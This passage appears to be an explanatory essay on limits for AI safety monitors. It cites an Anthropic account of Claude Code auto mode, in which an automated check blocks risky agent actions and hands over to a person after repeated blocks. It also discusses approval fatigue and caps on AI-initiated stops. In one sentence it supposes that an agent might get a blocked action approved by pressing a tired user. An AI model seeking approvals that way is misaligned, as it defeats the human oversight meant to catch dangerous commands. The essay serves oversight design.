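A cap can still reduce safety if the AI is the better judge. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. A bank with a monitor that good might not want to silence it after five warnings. It could allow unlimited warnings that clerks can ignore, and cap the holds that interrupt their work. The evidence on approval fatigue supports capping holds, since each one requires a person's attention.

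When one AI system oversees another, reaching a limit on interventions can stop the overseen system rather than leave it free to act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check with such a limit. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands over to a person. If no one is available, it ends the process.

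This limit works as an alarm. In an early test on 10,000 real actions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so a session that reaches the limit sooner probably has something wrong with it. The weak point is the person who takes over, because the testers did worst late in long sessions. An agent determined to get an action approved might have more success with a tired user than with the check. Users may be more alert after an alarm, but the experiment didn't test that. Ending the session avoids the problem but leaves work unfinished.

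A human's power to stop an AI system should not run out. Stops made by an AI system need different treatment, because a system that could halt all of a bank's payments would have great power over people even if it could do so only once. The bank could let the system stop payments in an emergency and have the stop lapse after an hour unless a person confirms it.
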